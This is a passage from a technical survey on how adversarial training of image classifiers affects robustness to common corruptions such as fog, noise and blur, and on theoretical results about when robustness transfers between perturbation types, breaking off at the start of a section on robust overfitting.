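Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard benchmark, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 distortions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. The distortions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are not supposed to train on the test distortions.

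The two scores are mean accuracy over all distortions and severities, and mean corruption error (mCE). For each distortion, the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities is divided by the same sum for a baseline network, originally AlexNet. The mCE is the average of these ratios, times 100, so the baseline scores 100 and lower is better.

Adversarial training can improve one score and worsen the other. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that it raised mean accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81% but worsened mCE from 100 to 108, with an ordinary network as the baseline. The ordinary network misclassified only 5% of brightened images and the adversarially trained one 13%, a ratio of about 2.6. On glass blur, errors fell from 43% to 20%, a ratio of 0.46. The mCE averages these ratios, so an eight-point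 loss on brightened images, which are easy to classify, outweighs a 23-point gain on glass blur, which is hard.

The file format also affects measured accuracy. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a noise-trained network on the strongest Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves, but 10% on the published files.

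### Effects on each kind of distortion

The table gives the CIFAR-10-C accuracies that Yin and colleagues measured, with the noises and blurs averaged. "Noise training" means ordinary training on images with random Gaussian noise added.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Noise (three kinds) | 64.1% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
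| Blur (five kinds) | 75.1% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 90.8% | 85.4% |
| Elastic stretching | 86.0% | 84.3% | 81.8% |
| Snow | 85.1% | 88.4% | 82.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise, blur, pixelation and compression, and reduced it on all the other distortions. Some of these losses only reflect lower accuracy on clean images. For example, the adversarially trained network scored almost the same on brightened images as on clean ones. But fog lowered its accuracy by 15 points, compared with six for the ordinary network.

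The harm from adversarial training grows with the severity of the distortion. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry's published adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against an ordinary network. At the mildest contrast setting it was eight percentage points less accurate, about the gap expected from its lower accuracy on undistorted images. At the most severe setting the gap was 30 points (55.3% compared with 85.7%). In the densest fog, the adversarially trained network scored 44.2% and the ordinary one 76.6%.

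Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, object that ImageNet-C counts noise and blur too heavily and leaves out rotations, shifts and hidden objects. They show that training on one kind of noise protects against other kinds, and that the same holds for blur, so these distortions partly repeat the same test. However, giving noise, blur, weather and digital effects equal weight barely changes the results of Yin and colleagues, in which mean accuracy still rises from 77.4% to 80.7%. The missing distortions could matter more, since Mądry's MNIST network handled shifts badly.

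### Noise and the nearest adversarial example

Ford and colleagues explain why protection against small attacks should also help with noise. Suppose that a classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from those it gets wrong. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The ℓ2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

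d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, from the original. An error rate of 1% at that distance implies an adversarial example more than twenty times closer.

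Ford and colleagues compared the two quantities on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that most images lay close to the line given by the formula, even though neural networks are not linear. By a related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of all noisy copies must lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error if μ is below one half, whatever the classifier's shape. A network can therefore become robust around noisy images only by making fewer mistakes on them.

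In their experiments, adversarial training and noise training each increased both the distance to the nearest error and accuracy in noise. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while noise training increased accuracy more. Several published defences that relied on gradient masking did not improve accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test can be an easy way to expose a false claim of robustness.

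Mądry's MNIST network is an exception. It resists small ℓ∞ changes, but it was less accurate than an ordinary network on images with Gaussian noise (78.2% compared with 96.9%) and on images with random pixels turned black (27.5% compared with 81.4%). Ford and colleagues attribute this to pixel rounding, the MNIST shortcut that Schott and colleagues had demonstrated.

### The frequency account

The link with noise does not explain the harm from fog. Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry edges, texture and fine grain. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies.

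Ordinary networks use both high and low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on images with the low frequencies filtered out and still got more than 50% accuracy, although the pictures were almost invisible to people. With only the lowest frequencies left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour and accuracy was above 30%.

Fine detail is usually faint, so an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each pixel value slightly can erase or fake it. Changes of that size hardly affect a large dark shape. Fine detail therefore becomes an unreliable guide to the label during adversarial training, and the network comes to depend more on low frequencies.

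An adversarially trained network relies less on high frequencies and more on low ones. This helps with noise, which has far more of its energy in high frequencies than photographs do, and with blur, which mostly removes high frequencies. But fog adds a smooth haze and a loss of contrast flattens broad areas of light and dark, so both mainly change the low frequencies that the network now relies on more.

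Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the very lowest. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

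They also trained a network without attacks but with a filter in front of it that removed high frequencies. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 56.8% to 87.7%, while accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 81.9% and on contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%. This is good evidence for the account, because discarding high frequencies was enough to produce a similar pattern of gains and losses.

Training on low-frequency noise doesn't always protect against low-frequency distortions, so frequency content alone doesn't determine which distortions a kind of training will help with. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency content as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but still needs low ones, because photographs hold so much of their information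 there.

### Smaller training budgets

The networks in these comparisons had trained at budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the budget instead. Their ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 74.5% on CIFAR-10-C. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than no adversarial training. (Mądry's network, which Ford and colleagues tested, did better at 8/255, but it is a larger network trained with different settings.)

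Their results for ℓ2 training show how the best budget depends on the distortion:

| ℓ2 training budget | All 15 distortions | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 47.1% | 56.6% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 76.7% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

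Raising the perturbation budget used in training to 0.1 gives nearly all the gain in accuracy on noise. Accuracy on fog and contrast drops even at the smallest budget and keeps falling as the budget grows, so any gain on noise comes with a loss on those two distortions. Average accuracy across the distortions is highest at a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget, so the network most robust to attacks is not the best one for random distortions.

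The distortions in CIFAR-10-C move an image about ten times further than an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 allows, so overlap between the distorted images and those allowed in adversarial training cannot explain these gains.

### ImageNet and fine-grained classes

Results on larger images are much less favourable. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested two published ℓ∞-trained networks on the full ImageNet-C.

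| Distortion | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |

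The frequency explanation fits the sharp drop in accuracy on fog and contrast, but it also predicts improvements on noise and defocus blur that did not occur. Lower accuracy on clean images explains part of this mismatch. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified about 60% of clean images correctly, compared with about 75% for the ordinary one. The ResNet-152 comparison is also imperfect, because the adversarially trained version had an extra denoising layer.

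Kireev and colleagues object that earlier studies used published networks without tuning the perturbation budget. But their own tuning helped little on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with full-sized images. The best ℓ∞ budget raised mean accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7%, and the best ℓ2 budget raised it to 48.4%. So a small budget can avoid most of the harm on larger images, but the eight-point gain seems to be specific to CIFAR-10.

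The effect of adversarial training may also depend on the type of class. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) tested adversarially trained networks on five datasets, including one of 200 bird species and one of 196 car models. They distorted the images with elastic stretching, hidden patches, noise, waves, colour saturation and blur, each just strong enough to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points. The adversarially trained networks generally lost more accuracy than the ordinary one, in some cases twice as much.

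*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Gulshad and Smeulders, 2021), a follow-up with a sixth dataset, found that adversarial training hurt on the fine-grained datasets but helped against all six distortions on STL-10, which has ten broad classes. On CIFAR-10 it helped with hidden patches and noise, made no difference to saturation and roughly doubled the loss from blur. A plausible reason for the harm on fine-grained datasets is that telling two similar birds apart requires fine detail that adversarially trained networks learn to ignore, though the experiments did not test this.

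Laugros and colleagues concluded that adversarial robustness and robustness to random distortions are independent. They used five broad classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish) and drew the strength of each distortion from a range. Gulshad and colleagues attribute their different conclusion to their own calibration, but the difference in classes could also contribute.

### Training on distortions instead

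For withstanding random distortions, training on other random changes usually works better than adversarial training. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of clean images and images with strong Gaussian noise, which raised its ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%. Excluding the noise categories, which resemble the training data, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Yin and colleagues trained a model with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, after removing the brightness and contrast edits. Its accuracy was 86% on CIFAR-10-C, and 95% on both the fog and contrast categories.

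Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on noisy images adapted to one strength of noise and did worse on weaker noise. Adding clean images to the training data raised its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%.

Gulshad and Smeulders trained first on clean images and then on a mixture of clean images and one natural distortion. Training on stretching or hidden patches helped with most of the other distortions, usually without lowering clean accuracy. They also report that it recovered accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, sometimes more than adversarial training did. But they had weakened the attack until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by only ten points, whereas standard attacks lower it to nearly zero. The result therefore shows some resistance to very small perturbations but is little evidence of resistance to perturbations of the usual size.

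### From average accuracy to the worst case

A classifier that does badly on random distortions will do at least as badly when an attacker chooses them. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-152 that recognises 4.6% of foggy images can recognise no more than that if an attacker chooses the fog. Good accuracy on random distortions is much weaker evidence about attacks. By the formula of Ford and colleagues, the nearest error is more than 0.5 away (the usual ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10) only if the error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 is below about three in ten million. A few thousand noisy copies of an image are too few to measure an error rate that low.

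Two networks can also rank differently under random distortions and adversarial attacks. Rusak's noise-trained ResNet-50 beat the adversarially trained one by 20 percentage points on ImageNet-C, but under an ℓ∞ attack of only 0.001 (about a quarter of one 8-bit colour step), it scored 28.1% and the adversarially trained network scored 58.5%.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) shows why random sampling misses many errors. It uses an artificial visual task where the true boundary between the classes is known. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find hard, but adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, including next to easy images.

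Adversarial training may not affect accuracy under random distortions in the same way as accuracy under worst-case distortions. The results agree for fog, since adversarial training lowered accuracy in random fog, and fog was also the one held-out attack against which Kang's strong ℓ2 training did not help. However, Kang's ℓ2 training helped against optimised snow, while the ℓ∞-trained network of Yin and colleagues lost accuracy in random snow. This comparison is only suggestive because the datasets and training norms also differ.

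The networks in these distortion tests are also all convolutional. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its architecture as well as its dataset and training method. The balance between gains on noise and losses on fog could therefore differ in vision transformers.

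## Theory of when robustness can and cannot transfer

In experiments so far, the effect of training against one perturbation type on robustness to another has ranged from a large gain to a clear drop. Researchers can prove which of these outcomes are unavoidable, but mostly for data or classifiers much simpler than photographs and deep networks. For deep networks, the available theorems give loose upper bounds on how far the loss can rise under a new perturbation type.

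### A task where two perturbation types conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that resisting two perturbation types at once can be impossible. They use an artificial task with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features per input:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

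When d is large, η is tiny and each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their sum can predict it reliably.

Two perturbation types are mutually exclusive if no classifier beats chance on the average of its accuracies under the two attacks. By Theorem 1, this holds here for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and ℓ1 changes of up to 2. Every classifier satisfies

½ × (error rate under ℓ∞ attack + error rate under ℓ1 attack) ≥ ½

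A program that always answers +1 does just as well, since it is right half the time whatever the attacker does.

Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, so that the ℓ∞ budget is 0.04, and let x₀ match the label 97.7% of the time. Two simple classifiers then have opposite weaknesses:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.04 | ℓ1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only x₀ | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

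For an input with label +1, the sum of the weak features has mean 200 and standard deviation 100, so it is positive 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower each of the 10,000 features by 0.04, which moves the mean of the sum to −200, even though each change is tiny compared with that feature's standard deviation. An ℓ1 attacker can lower the sum by only 2. However, an ℓ1 attacker can flip the strong feature x₀ from +1 to −1 by changing it by 2, while an ℓ∞ attacker can change it by only 0.04.

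The proof extends this to every classifier. Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker changes the weak features of a +1 input to look exactly like those of a −1 input, while the strong feature still points to +1. Suppose an ℓ1 attacker instead flips the strong feature of a −1 input. Both attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, with a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and an attacker with more options can only lower them.

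The argument also works for other pairs of norms ℓp and ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p below 2. It doesn't cover ℓ2 paired with ℓ∞, where Kang's grids show substantial transfer.

Theorem 1 is sensitive to the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh show that if the ℓ∞ budget falls from 2η to 1.5η, one classifier can resist both types fairly well, even with the ℓ1 budget raised from 2 to 3. It returns the sign of

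3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d)

Taking the sign of x₀ limits the damage an attacker can do by changing it, because the first term can only move between 3 and −3. In the example above, this classifier classifies about 67% of inputs correctly when the attacker can choose either perturbation type. No linear classifier can beat chance at these budgets, so robustness depends on the classifier's form as well as the data.

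On real photographs, a network can have some robustness to both types of perturbation at the usual budgets. The ℓ∞-trained ViT-B that Singh and colleagues tested on ImageNet did far better than chance under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but they suspect that networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some of the distribution's properties. If so, a network trained against ℓ∞ changes may lose robustness to sparse changes because it depends on a few strong features, as the classifier that reads only x₀ does. This would fit the MNIST results of Schott and colleagues, in which ℓ∞ training made a network easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

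### Pixel changes and shifts

Theorem 2 concerns the same average for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2η and small rotations and shifts. The features lie on a grid, and x₀ is normally distributed with the label as its mean. The weak features are interchangeable, so a shift matters only because it moves the strong feature to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

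For large N, no classifier can do much better than chance on the average of the two attacks, because the possible advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A classifier can withstand shifts by ignoring every position that x₀ might reach, but it then depends on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. If it uses x₀ instead, a shift can hide x₀ among the weak features. The proof shows that the shifted input then looks almost the same whether x₀ pointed to +1 or to −1.

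Tramèr and Boneh also estimated the effect numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error rate below 10% under ℓ∞ attack, and a different one does under shifts, but any single classifier must have an average error rate of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

This model leaves out much of what happens when a photograph shifts. Evidence for the label is usually spread over many pixels, which move together, and a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Engstrom and colleagues' measurements fit the theorem on MNIST, where ℓ∞ training made accuracy under rotations and shifts much worse, but not on CIFAR-10, where it made accuracy slightly better.

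Later work gives more support for a conflict between spatial and pixel robustness. *Can We Have It All?* (Kamath et al., 2021) proves a quantitative trade-off between the two, again in a simple statistical setting. In its neural network experiments, robustness to rotations and shifts dropped progressively as the pixel budget in adversarial training grew, and training on larger rotations and shifts progressively reduced robustness to pixel attacks. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) proves that, on another simple task, no linear classifier can exceed trivial accuracy against attackers who apply both kinds of change to the same image.

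### Guarantees that carry over between norms

A classifier that is robust to one set of perturbations is also robust to any subset of them. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) proves that robustness to both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations implies some robustness in every ℓp norm between them, even when none of the perturbation sets contains another.

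Their result uses certificates, which are proofs that no change within a stated radius alters the classifier's label for a given image. Gradient masking cannot inflate a certified radius, because the proof doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds.

Suppose a classifier has certificates for ℓ1 changes up to ε₁ and ℓ∞ changes up to ε∞, on images with d values. An ℓ2 change is then certainly harmless if it is too short to leave both sets, which means that its length is below

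√( ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1) )

At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, this gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.22, less than half the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The guarantee is much stronger if the classifier is linear. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, and a flat boundary that touches neither set must also miss every point on a straight line between them. The safe region therefore includes the whole convex hull of the two sets, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. For a norm ℓp, with q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, the safe radius is

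ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − r + r^q )^(1/q)

where r is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For ℓ2 this is very close to √(ε₁ε∞). At the same CIFAR-10 budgets it is about 0.61, so certificates for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ would cover the usual ℓ2 budget as well. The radius also doesn't depend on d, whereas the weaker guarantee shrinks as images get larger.

A network built from ReLU units (which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero) is linear within a region around each image, though not overall, so the stronger guarantee applies inside that region. Croce and Hein therefore added a term to the training loss that pushes both the decision boundary and the borders of the linear region away from each training image, in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distance.

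The method was tested on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2 for ℓ1, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for ℓ∞. Verification software proved that the classifier was robust to all three types on 35.4% of the test images. The true figure is at most 36.2%, because the classifier got the other 63.8% wrong, either under attack or without one. Clean accuracy was only 53.0%, and the ℓ∞ budget was a quarter of the usual one.

In the same test, the software could not certify any image against all three perturbation types together for a network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness. The attacks succeeded on only 51.9% of images, so the network may have had some robustness to all three that the software could not prove. A certificate for one norm guarantees robustness in another only if the second norm's perturbation set lies inside the first's.

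Croce and Hein also checked whether attacks find adversarial examples in the overlap between the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ sets. On ordinarily trained networks for four datasets, none of the adversarial examples from an ℓ1 attack fell within the ℓ∞ budget, and none from an ℓ∞ attack fell within the ℓ1 budget. Overlap alone is therefore a weak reason to expect robustness to transfer between these two perturbation types.

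A simpler guarantee covers norms with p below 1, which favour changes to very few values even more strongly than ℓ1 does. When colour values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ1 certificate of radius R ≥ 1 implies an ℓp certificate of radius R^(1/p), so an ℓ1 radius of 4 gives a radius of 16 for p = ½. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) uses this conversion as a baseline and reports much larger certified radii from a method designed for these norms. The guaranteed transfer is therefore much weaker than the protection that direct methods can achieve.

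### A bound on the gap between perturbation types

These geometric results apply to norms, and there is no similar formula for warps or fog. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives a bound that works for any perturbation type. The source, S, is the type used in training, and the target, T, is the type the attacker uses.

They call an adversary unforeseen only if T contains every change in S and some others, which guarantees that the loss under T is at least as large as under S. By this definition, an attacker who can only warp images is not unforeseen for an ℓ2-trained network, but one who can choose between warping and the original ℓ2 changes is. An ℓ2 attacker with a larger budget also counts. Kang and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any attack the designer did not know about.

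The trainer can measure only the worst-case loss on the training images under the source type, written L̂_S. What matters in use is L_T, the average worst-case loss on new images under the target type. The difference splits into two parts:

L_T − L̂_S = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S)

The first part is the gap between perturbation types, and the second is the gap between training images and new images. Robust overfitting widens the gap between training and new images. The train-and-test grids mostly measure the gap between perturbation types, because they compare attacks on the same test images.

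To bound the first part, Dai and colleagues divide the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g, which turns those numbers into scores for the classes. The variation of h over a perturbation type N is

V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

N(x) is the set of versions of image x that the type allows, and E is the average over images. Variation therefore measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same image. Theorem 4.2 of the paper then gives

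L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here ρ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss and σ is that of the top classifier. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input.

The proof compares the worst version of an image in T with the worst version in S. Their losses differ by at most ρ times the distance between their class scores, and the scores differ by at most σ times the distance between their features. Because T contains S, both versions belong to T, so their features are no further apart than the largest distance over T. Averaging over images gives the bound.

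The bound is useful only if the source loss is also low, because a small gap alone does not make a network robust. A network that gives every image the same scores has zero variation and no gap, but it is no better than guessing.

### Estimating variation for an unknown attack

The main practical problem is that V(h, T) depends on the target, which the trainer does not know. Dai and colleagues connect it to the source through an expansion function s. This is an increasing function that starts at s(0) = 0, approaches zero as its input does, and satisfies

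V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

for every feature extractor in the class under consideration. If such a function exists, lowering the source variation also lowers the limit on the target variation, and the trainer need not know T to do it. Their training method, variation regularisation, penalises source variation for this reason.

No expansion function exists if training uses only unchanged images and the class of extractors is unrestricted. Each image's source set then contains only that image, so source variation is zero for every extractor, but target variation can be large. The same problem can arise when training uses attacks, because a sufficiently flexible extractor could be constant on every source set and change sharply just outside it.

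Linear extractors cannot do this, because doubling a change to their input doubles its effect. For them, Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists between ℓp types and that it is a straight line. If the source is ℓ2 with a budget of 0.5 and the target adds ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their formula gives a slope of about 3.5B, where B is an upper bound on the ratio between the most and the least that the extractor stretches any direction.

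They have no such proof for neural networks. Instead, they measured source and target variation at 315 checkpoints from ResNet-18 networks for each source type. In the four pairs of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ types they examined, a line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, but the networks came from one family of training methods, and the result is weak evidence about networks or attacks outside the sample.

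The same paper uses these fitted lines to calculate the losses that the bound predicts, then compares them with the measured losses. Both networks in the table were trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The first had ordinary adversarial training and a source variation of 4.90. The second also had the variation penalty, which reduced its source variation to 0.98.

| Target type | Ordinary adversarial training: predicted loss | Measured loss | With variation penalty: predicted loss | Measured loss |
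|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ change of 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ2 change of 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| Spatial warping | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |

All six predicted losses are too high to be informative, because each exceeds the loss of about 2.30 that a classifier would get by giving each of the ten classes equal probability. The bound also wrongly predicts a higher loss for the larger ℓ∞ change than for warping, which did more damage to both networks.

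The effect was in the right direction, however. Under warping, the first network's loss rose by 4.20 above its source loss of 0.93, while the second network's loss rose by 0.85 above its source loss of 1.26. The second network, which had lower variation, had a much smaller gap but a somewhat higher loss on the training type.

Upper bounds estimated from fitted lines are also not guaranteed to hold. For one network trained on ℓ2 changes of 0.5, the estimated upper bound on the loss under ℓ2 changes of 1 was 1.91, but the measured loss was 1.93, so at least one of the estimated quantities in the bound must have been too low.

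### Tighter and more general bounds

The variation bound ignores how similar the two perturbation types are. It stays above zero even if S and T are identical. Dai and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, which replaces variation with a directed Hausdorff distance:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · E [ max over x₁ in T(x) of min over x₂ in S(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

This measure is the largest distance, in the network's features, from any image the attacker can make to the nearest image of the training type. It is zero when the two types are the same. It may also help explain transfer between types that look very different. A warped image may be far in pixel values from every image that ℓ2 perturbations can produce, but close to one of them in the network's features. If so, ℓ2 training could protect against warping, as it did in the experiments of Kang and colleagues, even if the two sets of images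 don't overlap. Testing this explanation would require measuring the feature distances for their networks.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues removed the requirement that the target contain the source. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, they consider any two attacks and measure how far each can move the network's raw output scores away from those for the clean image. The difference between the two worst-case losses is at most

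M₁ × (average largest movement under attack 1 + average largest movement under attack 2) + D

M₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and D accounts for the sampling error from using a finite number of images. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, D is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss, so almost all of the bound's looseness comes from the movements.

This version applies directly to a change from ℓ2 attacks to warping, which the strict 2022 definition excludes. A trainer can lower one of the two terms by penalising movement under the known attack, but cannot control the other, which depends on the unknown attack. The proof needs a loss with an upper limit and no sudden jumps. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary, so the theorem fits a capped version of the training loss better than it fits accuracy.

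Random perturbations permit a different kind of transfer guarantee. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) includes a lemma for moving from a simple distribution of perturbations to an unknown one, D. If the simple distribution is uniform over a box B, the chance of a failure A satisfies

P_D(A) ≤ C · V_B · P_u(A) + ε_B

P_u(A) is the failure rate under uniform perturbations, V_B is the volume of the box, C is an upper bound on the density of D inside the box, and ε_B is the chance that D produces a perturbation outside the box. If C · V_B is 10, ε_B is 0.5% and the uniform failure rate is 0.1%, the failure rate under D is at most 1.5%.

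The factor C · V_B can be enormous in high dimensions. If D is concentrated on half the range of each of 100 independent coordinates, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰. An attacker who always picks a failure has no finite density cap, so the lemma gives no guarantee against worst-case attacks. Its setting is closer to the tests with random blur and noise than to the grids of optimised attacks.

### Learning without knowing the perturbation type

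Bounds on a trained network do not show what information a trainer would need to guarantee robustness to an unknown perturbation type. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners with access to a perfect attack oracle. Given a classifier and a labelled example, the oracle either confirms that the classifier resists every allowed change to the example or returns a change that fools it.

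With such an oracle, a learner can become robust to any perturbation type without a description of it, if the class of possible classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is roughly the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner when examples arrive one at a time. But the oracle supplies examples of the target type during training, so the guarantee does not cover transfer to unseen types. Perfect oracles are also generally impossible to compute in practice. With an imperfect attack, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee robustness only to that attack, and only if it does not adapt.

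They also point out that adversarial training had no formal guarantee of generalising even to new attacks of the type used in training. A general guarantee for other types would first require a guarantee for that type.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) study a learner that knows a family of perturbation types containing the true one, but not which type it is. If the types are nested, such as ℓ2 balls of unknown radius, ordinary labelled examples can be enough to learn a robust classifier. This result holds if the class of available classifiers has finite VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) and contains one that is perfectly robust to the true type. Without a perfectly robust classifier, labelled examples alone are not enough in general, even for nested types.

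They also fail when the family combines two nested groups, such as ℓ1 balls and ℓ∞ balls. A one-dimensional version of an example in the paper shows why. Suppose one class sits at −3 and the other at 3, and the classifier is a boundary between them. If an attacker can move the left point up to 5 units to the right, the boundary must lie between 2 and 3. If an attacker can move the right point up to 5 units to the left, the boundary must lie between −3 and −2. The unattacked data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to determine which boundary to choose.

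The example also shows how training against one attack can reduce robustness to another. A boundary at 0 resists movements of nearly 3 units from either side. Moving it to 2.5 protects against the first attacker, but the second attacker then needs to move the right-hand point by only half a unit.

A learner with access to a perfect attack oracle can solve the problem for a small number of nested groups, again if a perfectly robust classifier exists. Lechner and colleagues also give a solution that needs no oracle, in which the learner trains one classifier for each group and abstains unless they all agree. In the example, it answers correctly at −3 and 3 and abstains across most of the space between them. The guarantee counts an abstention on an attacked input as a success, so it suits systems that can pass doubtful images to a person, but not those that must always return a label.

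## Overfitting during adversarial training

Running adversarial training for too long can make a network much less robust on new images, even when the attack stays the same. Dai and colleagues' decomposition separates this loss of robustness from the gap between perturbation types.

### The training curve

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) throughout training. They trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer, against ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, tenfold after 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and again after 150.

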